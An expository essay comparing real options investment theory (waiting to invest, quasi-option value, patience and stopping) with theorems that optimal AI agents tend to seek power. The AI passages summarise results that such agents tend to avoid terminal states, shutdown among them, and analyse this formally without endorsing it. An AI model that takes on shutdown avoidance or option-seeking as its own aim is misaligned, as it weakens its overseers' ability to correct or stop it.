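# World-state uncertainty and reward uncertainty as sources of option value

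## Two theories of why open options are worth having

Real options theory is the branch of investment economics that puts a price on being able to decide later. It treats a project that a firm could start but has not, such as a new factory, as an asset with its own value, and it explains why a firm may sensibly put off a project that would already make money. The power-seeking theorems come from the mathematics of artificial intelligence. They show that, in many environments, the best way for an agent to pursue most objectives is to avoid dead ends and keep a range of later choices open.

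The two theories reach conclusions that sound alike. A firm delays building a factory because prices may change, and an agent avoids dead ends under most objectives. In both cases, the effect seems to grow as the decision maker gives more weight to the distant future. If the theories describe the same phenomenon, economists' findings on interest rates and delay should carry over to agents that plan far ahead. Applying those findings to such agents could give the wrong answer if the phenomena are different, and the wording of the conclusions would not reveal the mistake.

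### What each theory takes as known

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, begin with a government that might build a canal through Everglades National Park. Building would irreversibly damage the ecology, while waiting leaves the government free to build later, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. In their formal model, a firm can pay to install a project at any time. The firm knows its objective and what the project would be worth if installed today, but not what it will be worth next year. This is world-state uncertainty, in which the agent knows its objective but is unsure how the world will turn out. By waiting, the firm can still gain if the project's value rises and can decline to invest if it falls. If investors are risk-neutral, the project's value has no expected growth, and the variance of its growth rate equals the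 interest rate, the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. A lower interest rate, which corresponds to greater patience, makes the option to invest more valuable and raises the project value at which the firm should invest, provided that the project's expected growth stays the same.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, fix the environment and vary the objective. The agent in their theory knows how its environment works and knows its own reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the environment. It acts optimally for that function. An observer may be unsure which reward function the agent is maximising, such as an engineer who knows where a system will operate but not the exact reward it will pursue. This is reward uncertainty. The theorems do not require it. One can take a single known reward function, shuffle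 its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count the shuffles that favour each action. If the environment has a suitable symmetry, at least as many shuffles favour the action with more options as favour the action with fewer.

Turner and colleagues' results on patience are less uniform than the investment result. In their main example, if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, an agent that looks only one step ahead is equally likely to prefer either of two branches, however many more options one of them offers later. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward tends to avoid any state it can never leave, and shutdown is often such a state. One theorem covers every degree of patience, given a strict enough symmetry in the environment, though it allows a tie when the agent has no patience at all. These results all concern optimal behaviour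 in finite environments, and Turner and colleagues warn that learned behaviour is rarely optimal.

### Terms for both theories

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward in each state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, a firm's plot of land may be vacant or hold a factory or a warehouse. While the plot is vacant, the firm can build either one or wait. The reward in each state is the plot's yearly income.

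A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "if the plot is vacant, build the factory; otherwise carry on."

The discount factor γ is the weight given to a reward one step later, and it is related to the discount rate ρ by γ = 1/(1+ρ). A more patient owner has a higher γ and therefore a lower ρ. At a discount rate of 25 per cent a year, γ is 0.8, so a payment of 100 next year counts as 80 today. At 5 per cent, γ is about 0.95 and the same payment counts as about 95. Turner and colleagues use "discount rate" for γ, while economists use it for ρ.

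The optimal value of a state is the largest expected discounted sum of rewards that any policy can collect from it:

V*(s) = max over policies of E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s.

Suppose the factory earns 1 a year forever, the warehouse earns less, the vacant plot earns nothing, building costs nothing and γ = 0.9. The factory state then has an optimal value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The vacant plot has an optimal value of 9, because the best policy is to build the factory at once, and the income starts a year later.

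An irreversible choice removes later options and can be undone only at a cost, if at all. The Everglades canal is an example. In an MDP, the extreme case is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. The factory is terminal if the firm can never clear the site. McDonald and Siegel point out that waiting would have no value in the investment model if the firm could always recover the investment cost, since it could invest now and change its mind for free.

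Option value is what a decision maker would give up to be able to choose later instead of committing now. If a landowner refuses an offer of 5 today for a binding promise to build, but would have accepted 6, the option value of staying uncommitted is between 5 and 6 for that landowner.

### The flexibility premium

Much of the resemblance between the two theories comes down to one piece of arithmetic. Let X(a) be the payoff of option a, which depends on something not yet known. The flexibility premium is the expected value of the best option chosen after learning, minus the value of the best option chosen before learning:

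flexibility premium = E[max X(a)] − max E[X(a)].

The two sides differ only in the order of the two operations. On the left, we choose after learning the facts and then average the results, while on the right, we average first and choose based on the averages. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) define the left side minus the right side as the expected value of perfect information, and use it to decide which public health studies are worth paying for.

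Suppose two options, A and B, have independent payoffs uniform on [0,1]. Committing to either one now yields 1/2 on average. The better of the two falls below x only if both do, which has probability x². Its density is therefore 2x, and its mean is the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1, or 2/3. The flexibility premium is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

The whole premium comes from the cases in which learning changes the choice, as a second way of calculating it shows. Suppose the decision maker would have picked A. Half the time, A turns out to be the better option and learning adds nothing. The other half of the time, B is better by 1/3 on average, so the overall gain is 1/6. Jackson and colleagues make this point with a pollution policy that a health authority will adopt only if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year. Their model's current estimate is 375, so the authority would not adopt the policy. If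 the true figure were 450, learning it would add nothing because the decision would stay the same. If it were 600, the authority would adopt the policy, and the gain would be the 100 strokes prevented above the threshold.

The premium can never be negative. Whatever the facts turn out to be, the best option given those facts pays at least as much as the option picked beforehand, because the option picked beforehand is still on the list. An inequality that holds in every case also holds on average. The premium is zero exactly when the option picked beforehand is certain to turn out best, or to tie for best. A great deal of uncertainty is compatible with that, as four pairs of payoffs show:

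| Payoffs of A and B | E[max] | max E | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both uniform on [0,1] and always equal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both uniform on [0,1] and independent | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| A uniform on [0,1], B always equal to 1 − A | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A uniform on [1/2,1], B uniform on [0,1/2] | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

Each option, taken alone, is equally uncertain in the first three rows, but the premium ranges from 0 to 1/4 because it depends on whether the facts can reverse the options' ranking. Adding options also raises the premium, but each one adds less than the last. For example, a third independent uniform option raises the expected maximum from 2/3 to 3/4.

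The formula for the flexibility premium leaves out time, so the premium is not yet an option value. Suppose learning takes one step, waiting gives no reward, and either option gives a single reward when the decision maker takes it. Waiting is then worth γ × 2/3, and committing at once is worth 1/2. At γ = 0.9, the right to choose later is worth 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Below γ = 3/4, the decision maker does better to commit at once, so that right is worth nothing, although the flexibility premium is still 1/6.

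The numbers 1/2 and 2/3 also appear in the power-seeking theory. Turner and colleagues draw the reward of each state independently and uniformly from [0,1] and calculate the average reward per step that an optimal agent earns after its starting state. They call this rescaled average POWER. It is 1/2 in a terminal state and 2/3 in a state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state, so the difference is again 1/6.

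The two theories differ in what they average over. In the investment case, the average is over possible futures, and a single firm that does not know which future will arrive would pay to find out before choosing. In the power-seeking case, the average is over reward functions. Each agent already knows its own reward function and takes the maximum immediately, without waiting to learn anything. The figure of 2/3 is the observer's average over many possible agents. No single agent need be willing to give up 1/6 in reward for the wider state, and an agent whose reward is highest in the dead end would give up nothing.

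### What would make it one mechanism

For this comparison, two effects share a mechanism if the same quantity drives both, the same conditions produce that quantity, and it changes in the same way when those conditions change. If the effects share only a conclusion, the analogy is superficial. For example, a shop may raise the price of bread because flour costs more or because more people want bread. Sales fall in the first case and rise in the second, so a shop that treated the two as one mechanism would order the wrong amount of flour.

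The flexibility premium and the claim that an action is optimal for most reward functions do not meet the requirement of a common quantity, because the premium is an average of payoffs and the claim is based on a count of reward functions. An action that is slightly better than the alternative under nine reward functions out of ten, but far worse under the tenth, can have a lower average payoff even though it is optimal for most of them.

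The conditions each theory needs are easier to check, because we can remove them one at a time. If the project's value has no expected growth, removing its randomness removes the firm's reason to wait. Turner and colleagues' main example has no randomness in the environment, yet the tendency to keep options open remains. This difference is not conclusive, because variation in rewards might be substituting for variation in the world. Whether it can depends on who is uncertain and whether they learn anything before acting.

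The direction of change needs the most care, because the same change can have opposite effects in two problems that share a formula. McDonald and Siegel note that their simplest case is formally identical to valuing a call option (a right to buy at a set price) that never expires, on a stock that pays dividends. Yet a higher interest rate lowers the value of the option in their investment problem and raises it in the standard treatment of stock options. These results are consistent because the two calculations hold different things fixed. The stock calculation holds the dividend rate fixed, so the stock's expected growth rises with the interest rate, while the investment calculation holds the project's growth fixed. A claim that patience has the same effect in both theories is therefore unclear unless it specifies what stays constant as patience changes.

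## How an uncertain world makes waiting valuable when the goal is known

An example from Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) shows where the value of waiting comes from. Siddiqui works through it with the same numbers in *TIØ 1*, a lecture course on energy finance. A firm can build a factory for 1,600. The factory will make one widget a year forever and cost nothing to run. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will either rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal probability, and then stay there forever. The firm cares only about profit and discounts at a fixed 10 per cent a year, so an income of 1 a year forever, starting next year, is worth 1/0.1 = 10 today.

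If the firm builds now, it pays 1,600, sells its first widget for 200 and expects an average price of 200 from next year onwards:

−1,600 + 200 + 10 × 200 = 600.

Suppose the firm waits a year instead and looks at the price before deciding. At a price of 300, a new factory is worth 300 + 10 × 300 = 3,300, so building earns 1,700. At a price of 100, the factory is worth only 1,100. Building would lose 500, so the firm stays out and earns nothing. From today's point of view, waiting is worth

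½ × 1,700/1.1 + ½ × 0 = 773.

Waiting therefore beats building now by 173, even though building now is profitable. The whole gain comes from the zero in the second term. A firm that promised today to build next year at whatever price it found would earn 1,700 or lose 500, which averages 600, or 545 after a year's discounting. Replacing the loss of 500 with zero adds ½ × 500/1.1 = 227. The delay costs 55, because the firm gives up 200 of revenue in the first year and saves only 145 by paying the 1,600 a year later. Subtracting this cost from the 227, before rounding, gives the gain of 173.

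The 227 is a flexibility premium discounted by one year. Next year, the firm's best choice is worth 850 on average if it sees the price before choosing, and 600 if it chooses before seeing the price. The premium is the difference, 250, and 250/1.1 is 227.

The gain from waiting doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Siddiqui shows that a firm that builds now can remove all of its price risk by selling futures contracts for 11 widgets at 200 each, for delivery next year. If the price rises, the factory is worth 3,300 and the contracts lose 1,100. If it falls, the factory is worth 1,100 and the contracts gain 1,100. The firm has 2,200 either way, and building now is still worth 600. Hedging removes the variation in the firm's profit, but it doesn't restore the choice of whether to build.

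Haugh (2016) argues in *Introduction to Real Options* that a good analysis of net present value, the standard sum of discounted costs and benefits, would also count the later choices. Haugh therefore sees no basis for the claim, which advocates of real options sometimes make, that results like this one show net present value to be a faulty guide. McDonald and Siegel make a compatible point by treating building today and building later as mutually exclusive projects. The firm should choose the one with the higher net present value, which here is the one worth 773.

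### Removing one ingredient at a time

Zhao, an economist at Iowa State University, says waiting has value when the payoff is uncertain, the investor can delay, delay brings information, and the investment is irreversible or costly to reverse. The factory example meets all four conditions, and the gain of 173 disappears if any one fails.

If the price is certain to stay at 200, the firm that waits earns the same profit a year later, which is worth 545 today, so it loses 55 by waiting. A little uncertainty doesn't change this result. If next year's price will be either 250 or 150, the factory is worth at least 1,650, which is more than it costs, so the firm would build in either case and waiting is again worth 545. Seeing the price in advance can change the decision only if the low price is below 1,600/11, or about 145. Uncertainty about the building cost can also make waiting worthwhile.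 Siddiqui also considers a case where the price stays at 200 but next year's building cost is either 2,400 or 800. Waiting is then worth 636, compared with 600 for building now.

The case for waiting changes if prices are as in the original example but the firm can return the factory next year for a full refund. If the price falls, the firm hands back a factory worth 1,100 and receives 1,600. This raises the value of building now by 227, from 600 to 827, while waiting is still worth 773. The refund protects the early builder from the low price just as waiting would have, and the early builder also collects the first year's revenue. With a partial refund, the firm would need to recover at least 1,480 of its 1,600 for building now to be as good as waiting.

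Siddiqui explains why refunds on that scale are rare in practice. Equipment built for one industry loses its appeal to other firms in that industry just when its owner wants to sell it. Buyers of general-purpose equipment cannot tell a good used machine from a bad one, so they offer an average price, and owners of good machines hesitate to sell.

If the firm can wait but must decide next year before it sees the price, waiting is worth 545 and the firm should build now. The value of waiting also depends on how the firm gets its information. In the example, it learns the price whether or not it has built. But Siddiqui notes that a firm may do better to start the first phase of a project early if it can discover the cost only by starting work. Uncertainty then favours acting over waiting.

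Finally, suppose the firm must build now or lose the chance. The price is just as uncertain and the cost just as irreversible, but the firm can't wait to learn the price before deciding, so it builds and expects 600. Competition often puts firms between this case and the original one. A rival may enter first while a firm waits, and that risk lowers the value of waiting without removing it.

### Why bad news sets the standard

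Siddiqui lets today's price vary and assumes that it will rise or fall by half next year. The firm should then build now only if today's price is above 249. If the price will instead rise or fall by three quarters, which leaves the average future price unchanged, the firm should build now only if today's price is above 388.

The size of the possible price rise has no effect on the trigger. If the price rises, the firm will own a factory from next year onwards whether it builds now or waits, and it will sell at the same high price, so the rise cancels out when we compare the two plans. The plans then differ only in the first year's revenue, the timing of the cost, and the loss that an early builder suffers if the price falls. With the probabilities held constant, only a deeper fall raises the trigger. Economists call this the bad news principle, which Siddiqui credits to Bernanke (1983).

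If the price can again rise or fall by half in the second year, the lowest price that justifies building today goes up from 249 to about 300, because the firm can gain by waiting in more situations. The next step is to let the price, or the project's value, change at every moment.

### The investment trigger when value never stops moving

McDonald and Siegel do this with the project's value V, which is what the completed project would be worth if the firm installed it today. Over a short time dt, V changes by

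dV = μV dt + σV dz,

where μ is the drift, or expected growth rate, and σ is the volatility. The term dz is a random shock with a mean of zero and a variance of dt. The firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time to receive V, and it discounts at the rate ρ. The drift has to be lower than ρ, because otherwise the firm could always gain by waiting a little longer.

The opportunity never expires, so the firm's problem depends only on the current value of V and not on the date. It therefore needs one number, the investment trigger V*, and should invest the first time V reaches it. At that moment it gains V* − I. Seen from an earlier time, when V is still below the trigger, the plan is worth

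(V* − I) × D(V),

where D(V) is the expected discount factor for the wait. It is close to 1 if V is just below the trigger and close to 0 if V is very low.

D(V) is the present value of a claim that pays 1 when V reaches the trigger, so it must be expected to grow at the rate ρ. Two things make it grow: the drift in V, and the fluctuations in V, which matter because D is curved. Adding the two gives

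½σ²V²D″ + μVD′ = ρD.

A power of V solves this equation. Substituting D = V^b and dividing by V^b leaves

½σ²b(b − 1) + μb − ρ = 0.

The left side is negative at b = 0 and at b = 1, so one root is negative and the other is greater than 1. The negative root would make D enormous as V approached zero, even though the chance of reaching the trigger should approach zero, so b must be the positive root. Since D must equal 1 at the trigger, D(V) = (V/V*)^b.

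The number b measures how expensive it is to hold out for more. Raising the trigger by 1 per cent lowers the expected discount factor by about b per cent. At the best trigger, the gain from holding out for one more unit of value exactly balances this loss:

1 = b(V* − I)/V*, which gives V* = b/(b − 1) × I.

Since b is greater than 1, the trigger is always above the cost. If μ = 0 and σ² = ρ, the equation for b becomes b(b − 1) = 2, so b = 2 and the trigger is twice the cost, as in McDonald and Siegel's rule of thumb. The table below uses the formula with a discount rate of 2 per cent and no drift. The last column shows the opportunity's value when V = I, so that investing immediately would earn nothing.

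| Volatility σ (per year) | b | Trigger V*/I | Value of the opportunity per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.56 | 1.64 | 0.18 |
| 14% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 1.62 | 2.62 | 0.34 |
| 32% | 1.31 | 4.27 | 0.49 |

McDonald and Siegel put the stock market's annual volatility at 20 per cent, so the larger triggers do not depend on extreme assumptions. The same formula gives a trigger for yearly earnings. In *Investment under Uncertainty with Strategic Debt Service*, Sundaresan and Wang assume an interest rate of 6 per cent, volatility of 15 per cent and no drift. Without taxes or debt, their firm invests when the project's yearly earnings reach 9.2 per cent of its cost. If earnings were certain to stay constant, 6 per cent would be enough.

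Volatility raises the trigger because it lowers b. In the equation, a larger σ² makes the left side positive at the old value of b, so b must fall to bring it back to zero. The economic reason is that the firm can ignore bad outcomes. A firm that has not invested would decline the project whether its value had fallen by 30 per cent or 80 per cent, so the larger fall does it no more harm. It does benefit from large rises, which higher volatility makes more likely. Waiting for a higher value therefore involves less expected discounting.

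This argument compares projects that have the same current value V. McDonald and Siegel show that the result can reverse when investors are averse to risk. If the project's value moves with the stock market, greater variance makes investors demand a higher return, which lowers the value of the opportunity and may outweigh the direct effect of volatility. The trigger also falls if V is expected to shrink. If V will shrink by 5 per cent a year on average, for instance because competitors are catching up, the trigger in the 14 per cent row drops from 2.00 to 1.20. If a rival's invention might also wipe out the opportunity at any time, with a probability of λ per year, the firm should replace ρ with ρ + λ. On its own, a 2 per cent yearly risk of this kind lowers the same trigger from 2.00 to 1.64.

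The height of the trigger is also a poor measure of how much firms will invest. With no drift, a project that starts at V = I and has a trigger of 2I has only an even chance of ever reaching it, so the firm never builds half of such projects. But among projects that do reach a given level, the more volatile ones tend to reach it sooner. Higher volatility therefore raises the trigger but also brings some projects to it more quickly.

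### Postponement and learning

Environmental economists also arrived at a version of option value, by studying decisions to develop natural land that nobody could later restore (Arrow and Fisher 1974; Henry 1974). They argued that an ordinary cost-benefit calculation leaves out one benefit of preserving the land, which is that the decision maker can use what it learns in the meantime. This benefit is called the quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without learning. For the factory it is 773 − 545 ≈ 227, the discounted flexibility premium on next year's choice.

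Both of these values assume that the firm does not build this year. News about the price is worth 227 to a firm that has kept its choice open, but nothing to a firm that has already built, because building is irreversible and leaves no decision for the news to improve. *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, 2004) explains this role of irreversibility, drawing on earlier work by Hanemann.

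Dixit and Pindyck use a different subtraction to calculate option value. They start with the value of the firm's best choice when it may build now or later, and subtract the value of its best choice when it must build now or never. For the factory, this is 773 − 600 = 173, which is also the firm's option value in the sense defined earlier.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (published as a journal article in 2000), argued that the two values are formally equivalent. He wrote both as the difference between an expected maximum and a maximum of expectations, and reasoned that postponing has value only because the firm learns while it waits. To reach this result, he cancelled the terms for building now from both sides of the subtraction. Those terms do not cancel in the factory example. One side is the larger of 600 and 773, which is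 the value of waiting, and the other is the larger of 600 and 545, which is the value of building now, so the difference is 173 rather than 227.

In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, Mensink and Requate (2005) pointed out the flaw in equating the two values. They split Dixit and Pindyck's value into the quasi-option value and a pure postponement value, which is the gain or loss from acting later without learning anything. For the factory, the quasi-option value is 227 and the postponement value is −55, which sum to 173 after rounding. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Fisher conceded in 2005 that the two concepts are equal only in special cases. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt find that Fisher overlooked the case in which a firm that expects to learn nothing would invest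 immediately, and that Mensink and Requate left out the case in which such a firm would wait. The two values can coincide in that second case.

Some variations on the factory example show how far the two parts can vary independently. In the first three rows, the price is 200 now and then either 300 or 100. In the last row, it is 100 now and certain to be 300 from next year. All values are in today's money.

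| Case | Build now | Promise to build next year | Wait, then choose | Postponement | Learning | Dixit-Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 1,600 | 600 | 545 | 773 | −55 | 227 | 173 |
| Cost 1,200 | 1,000 | 909 | 955 | −91 | 45 | 0 |
| Cost 2,200 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Cost 1,600, price certain to rise | 1,500 | 1,545 | 1,545 | 45 | 0 | 45 |

At a cost of 1,200, learning is still worth 45, but the delay costs 91, so the firm should build now. The right to wait is then worth zero rather than a negative amount, because the firm doesn't have to use it. At a cost of 2,200, delay by itself neither helps nor hurts, and the two definitions agree. The last row has no uncertainty. The firm gains 45 by waiting because the first year's revenue of 100 is less than the 145 it saves by paying later. An observer who saw this firm delay might wrongly conclude that it was being cautious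 about an uncertain future.

Economists disagree about which value is more useful. The 2015 paper favours Dixit and Pindyck's, partly because the quasi-option value ignores what the firm forgoes this year. If the factory earned an extra 100 in its first year, the value of the right to wait would fall from 173 to 73, while the quasi-option value would stay at 227. Traeger agrees that Dixit and Pindyck's version makes the simpler decision rule, but he finds the quasi-option value useful for explaining the trade-off because it isolates the gain from learning. That separation justifies the extra arithmetic when comparing mechanisms, because a change in the discount rate affects both the cost of delay and the value of later news, and the total alone would not show how each had changed.

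### From the model to real firms

The theory describes what a firm should do, but a firm could easily follow a simpler rule. Siddiqui notes that firms in practice wait until the price of their output is well above its long-run average cost. The theory predicts such a margin, but a firm might also demand one because it distrusts its own forecasts.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to check whether the margin widens when firms expect more volatility. This requires an investment that the firm cannot undo, some freedom over its timing, and a measure of the volatility that firms expected when they decided. Oil drilling comes close to meeting these requirements. A company cannot recover the cost of a well once it has drilled it, and the oil usually stays in the ground if the company waits. Researchers can estimate the volatility that the market expects from the prices of options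 on oil futures. If companies follow the theory, they should at first drill fewer wells when expected volatility rises, even if the expected oil price stays the same.

Even a company that accepted the theory might not respond by the right amount. Haugh points out that real investment problems often have too many variables and constraints to solve exactly, and that companies often discount every outcome at one fixed rate, which is not a correct way to price an option. Constraints can also rule out choices included in a model. In a standard textbook example, the owner of a gold mine stops digging whenever the gold price falls below the cost of extraction. Haugh notes that politics might not allow this, since most of the mine's workers would lose their jobs. A model that includes the option to stop would then overstate the mine's value.

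## How patience changes the value of waiting

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the firm in the factory example gains 173 by waiting a year to see the price. At 5 per cent, it does better to build at once. An income of 1 a year forever is then worth 20 today instead of 10, so building now is worth

−1,600 + 200 + 20 × 200 = 2,600.

If the firm waits and the price rises to 300, the factory is worth 6,300 and building earns 4,700. If the price falls to 100, the factory is worth 2,100 and building still earns 500. Waiting is therefore worth

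½ × 4,700/1.05 + ½ × 500/1.05 = 2,476,

which is 124 less than building now. Seeing the price first doesn't help this firm, because it would build at either price.

Here greater patience makes the firm act sooner. In McDonald and Siegel's model, a lower interest rate raises the project value at which the firm should invest, which seems to imply the opposite. Both results are correct, and they differ because the two calculations hold different things fixed.

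The table below repeats the factory calculation at other rates, with the same cost and prices. The last two columns give the quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's option value.

| Discount rate | Build now | Wait, then choose | Value of learning | Value of the right to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,600 | 2,476 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 1,100 | 1,134 | 116 | 34 |
| 10% | 600 | 773 | 227 | 173 |
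| 15% | −67 | 304 | 304 | 304 |
| 20% | −400 | 83 | 83 | 83 |

The right to wait is worth nothing if the firm is very patient or very impatient. It builds at once if its discount rate is below about 7.6 per cent, waits to see the price if the rate is between 7.6 and 23.1 per cent, and drops the project if the rate is higher, because even a price of 300 would not cover the cost.

Waiting becomes less attractive for two reasons as the discount rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent. Delay costs more, because the firm still gives up 200 of revenue but saves only 76, instead of 145, by paying the 1,600 a year later. Learning next year's price also becomes worthless, but only because the low price still brings in 100 a year, which is now enough to justify building. If next year's price were instead either 400 or 0, the average would be the same, but the factory would be unprofitable at a price of 0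 whatever the discount rate. Waiting would then be worth 3,238 at 5 per cent, compared with 2,600 for building now.

### Value triggers and profit triggers

Suppose again that the price will rise or fall by half next year. At 10 per cent, the firm should wait unless today's price is at least 249. At 5 per cent, this threshold falls to 140. The more patient firm therefore builds at a lower price, but it requires a larger margin of value over cost. At the threshold price, the factory is worth 1.83 times its cost at 5 per cent, compared with 1.71 times at 10 per cent.

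The continuous model gives the same split. Its trigger is V*/I = b/(b − 1), where b is the positive root of ½σ²b(b − 1) + μb − ρ = 0. In the next table, the volatility σ is 20 per cent and the discount rate varies in three ways.

| Discount rate ρ | V*/I with drift fixed at 0 | V*/I with payout rate fixed at 4% | Yearly profit at the trigger, as a share of I, with drift fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
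| 2% | 2.62 | 1.71 | 5.2% |
| 4% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 8.0% |
| 8% | 1.64 | 2.78 | 13.1% |

With no drift, the equation for b becomes b(b − 1) = 50ρ, so b is 1.62, 2.00 and 2.56 in the three rows. Patience changes only the penalty for waiting, because the project's value follows the same random process at every discount rate. Raising the trigger by 1 per cent lowers the expected discount factor by about 1.6 per cent at a discount rate of 2 per cent and by about 2.6 per cent at a rate of 8 per cent, so a more patient firm sets a higher trigger.

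The payout rate is ρ − μ, the gap between the return that the firm requires and the growth rate of the project's value. It corresponds to a stock's dividend, which an investor misses while waiting to buy. If the payout rate stays at 4 per cent, the project's value must shrink by 2 per cent a year when ρ is 2 per cent, and grow by 4 per cent a year when ρ is 8 per cent. The impatient firm in this column is therefore waiting for a growing project and the patient firm for a shrinking one, and this difference in growth affects the value of waiting more than the difference in patience does. The standard result for stock options rests on this comparison, which McDonald and Siegel considered less interesting for investment.

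The last column assumes that the firm will keep the project and collect a yearly profit π whose expected level stays constant. The project is then worth π/ρ. Multiplying the value trigger by ρ gives the profit trigger, which is lower for a patient firm even though its value trigger is higher. When ρ is 2 per cent, the profit trigger is 0.02 × 2.62, or 5.2 per cent of the cost.

To compare two firms that differ only in patience, we should hold fixed whatever does not depend on the firm. If both would sell the finished project at the same market price, V does not depend on the firm, so the column with fixed drift gives the right comparison. If both would keep the project, they value the same profits differently, so we should compare their profit triggers. The payout rate depends on ρ, so holding it fixed for firms with different ρ means comparing them on different projects.

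Part of patience's effect on the value trigger does not depend on uncertainty. Wong (2006), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment Timing in a Real Options Model*, gives the trigger for a project whose value grows with certainty at rate μ, which in the notation used here is V* = ρI/(ρ − μ). With growth of 1 per cent a year, the trigger is 2.00 times the cost for a firm with a discount rate of 2 per cent and 1.14 times the cost for a firm with a rate of 8 per cent. Both firms know how the project's value will grow, but the more patient one is more willing to wait.

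A higher trigger does not always mean a later investment. In *Real options and the perverse effect of interest rates on investment timing*, Gutiérrez (2021) measures the effect of interest rates by the expected time until the firm invests, and finds that the sign of the effect depends on the variable the firm watches and on which parameters the model takes as given. He finds, for example, that a higher rate tends to bring investment forward when the project starts far below its trigger.

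With a fixed payout rate, raising ρ from 8 to 10 per cent raises the trigger from 2.78 to 3.22 times the cost, but it also raises the project's growth from 4 to 6 per cent a year. The average wait to reach the trigger falls from 51 to 29 years for a project worth exactly its cost today, but rises from about 1.5 to 4.4 years for one already worth 2.7 times its cost.

### Paying once or paying every year

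When a firm keeps the project, patience affects its decision in three ways. A lower ρ puts more weight on later gains, through b, which gives the firm more reason to hold out for a better moment. It also raises the value of the project, since a profit of 8 a year forever is worth 100 at a discount rate of 8 per cent and 400 at 2 per cent. Finally, it lowers the cost of capital, ρI, which is the amount the firm saves by putting off a payment of I for a year.

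The profit trigger combines these effects:

π* = ρI × b/(b − 1).

As ρ falls from 8 to 2 per cent, the capital cost ρI falls by three quarters. The multiple b/(b − 1) rises from 1.64 to 2.62, a factor of about 1.6, so the profit trigger falls to about 40 per cent of its earlier level. This already accounts for the higher project value, since π/ρ exceeds I exactly when π exceeds ρI.

Changing the form of the cost separates the two. Suppose the firm pays nothing at the start but commits itself to paying c a year forever, for example under a lease that it can never break. The commitment has a present value of c/ρ, so the trigger becomes

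π*/ρ = b/(b − 1) × c/ρ, which gives π* = b/(b − 1) × c.

The firm should now wait until profit reaches 2.62 times c at a discount rate of 2 per cent, 2.00 times c at 4 per cent and 1.64 times c at 8 per cent, so a more patient firm waits for a higher profit. The project is still worth four times as much at 2 per cent as at 8 per cent, but its cost is also four times as high. These two effects cancel, leaving only the greater weight that a patient firm gives to later gains. A rise in the project's value makes a patient firm invest sooner only if the cost does not rise with it.

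The two kinds of cost differ most as the discount rate approaches zero and b approaches 1. With a yearly cost, the required multiple of c then grows without limit. With a lump-sum cost, substituting the equation for b into the profit trigger gives π*/I = ½σ²b², which falls towards ½σ², or 2 per cent of the cost at a volatility of 20 per cent. Even an almost perfectly patient firm would wait for that level of profit, although any steady profit above zero would eventually repay the outlay. The more patient firm also has the lower profit trigger if profits are expected to grow or shrink, provided that the growth rate is the same for both firms and low enough for the project to have a finite value.

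### A general result about stopping

Waiting to invest is an example of a stopping problem, in which the only decision is when to end a process. The agent receives a stream of payoffs, positive or negative, until it stops, and a final payoff when it does. Quah and Strulovici (2013), in *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, proved that if the final payoff can never be negative, a more patient agent stops no earlier than a less patient one and values the whole problem at least as highly. The result covers random payoffs and an agent that learns over time.

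Their definition of patience doesn't require constant discount rates. Let α(t) and β(t) be the weights that two agents give to a payoff at time t. Agent β is more patient if the ratio β(t)/α(t) never falls as t increases. With constant rates, this means β has the lower rate.

The proof starts from the less patient agent's best plan. As long as this agent continues, its expected remaining payoffs, discounted at its own rate, must total at least zero, because otherwise it would stop. If the more patient agent copied the plan, it would give later payoffs more weight than the less patient agent does, and the extra weight would grow over time. Each increase in weight applies to all remaining payoffs, which have a non-negative expected total, so it can't reduce the plan's value.

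For example, consider a project that pays −10 today, 5 next year and 8 the year after. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, it is worth 1.16. The two later payoffs are worth 11.16, of which the last contributes 6.61. An agent with a discount rate of 5 per cent gives both payoffs 4.8 per cent more weight, which adds 0.53. It increases the weight of the last payoff by a further 5 per cent or so of its original weight, which adds 0.33. Together, these increases raise the project's value to 2.02.

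The more patient agent therefore gets at least as much from the copied plan as the less patient agent does, and it may have a better plan of its own. The same is true from any later moment, so whenever the less patient agent would gain by continuing, the more patient one would too. This means the more patient agent doesn't stop first.

This argument holds only if the agent can stop at any time. Suppose a contract pays 10 today and costs 12 next year. If agents can leave after the first payment, they all take the 10 and leave. If they must take the whole contract or none of it, an agent with a discount rate of 10 per cent refuses, because the contract is worth −0.9 to that agent. An agent with a rate of 25 per cent values the contract at 0.4 and accepts. The less patient agent then stays in longer and values the contract more. The proof rules out a negative remaining total, and that step fails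 when the agent is forced to make the second payment.

The final payoff must also be non-negative, because an impatient agent prefers to put off a cost. Suppose a repair costs 100 today or 108 next year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the later bill is equivalent to about 103 today, so the owner should repair now. At 10 per cent, it is equivalent to about 98, so the owner should wait. Quah and Strulovici cite a similar example from Amartya Sen, in which a more patient agent stops polluting earlier.

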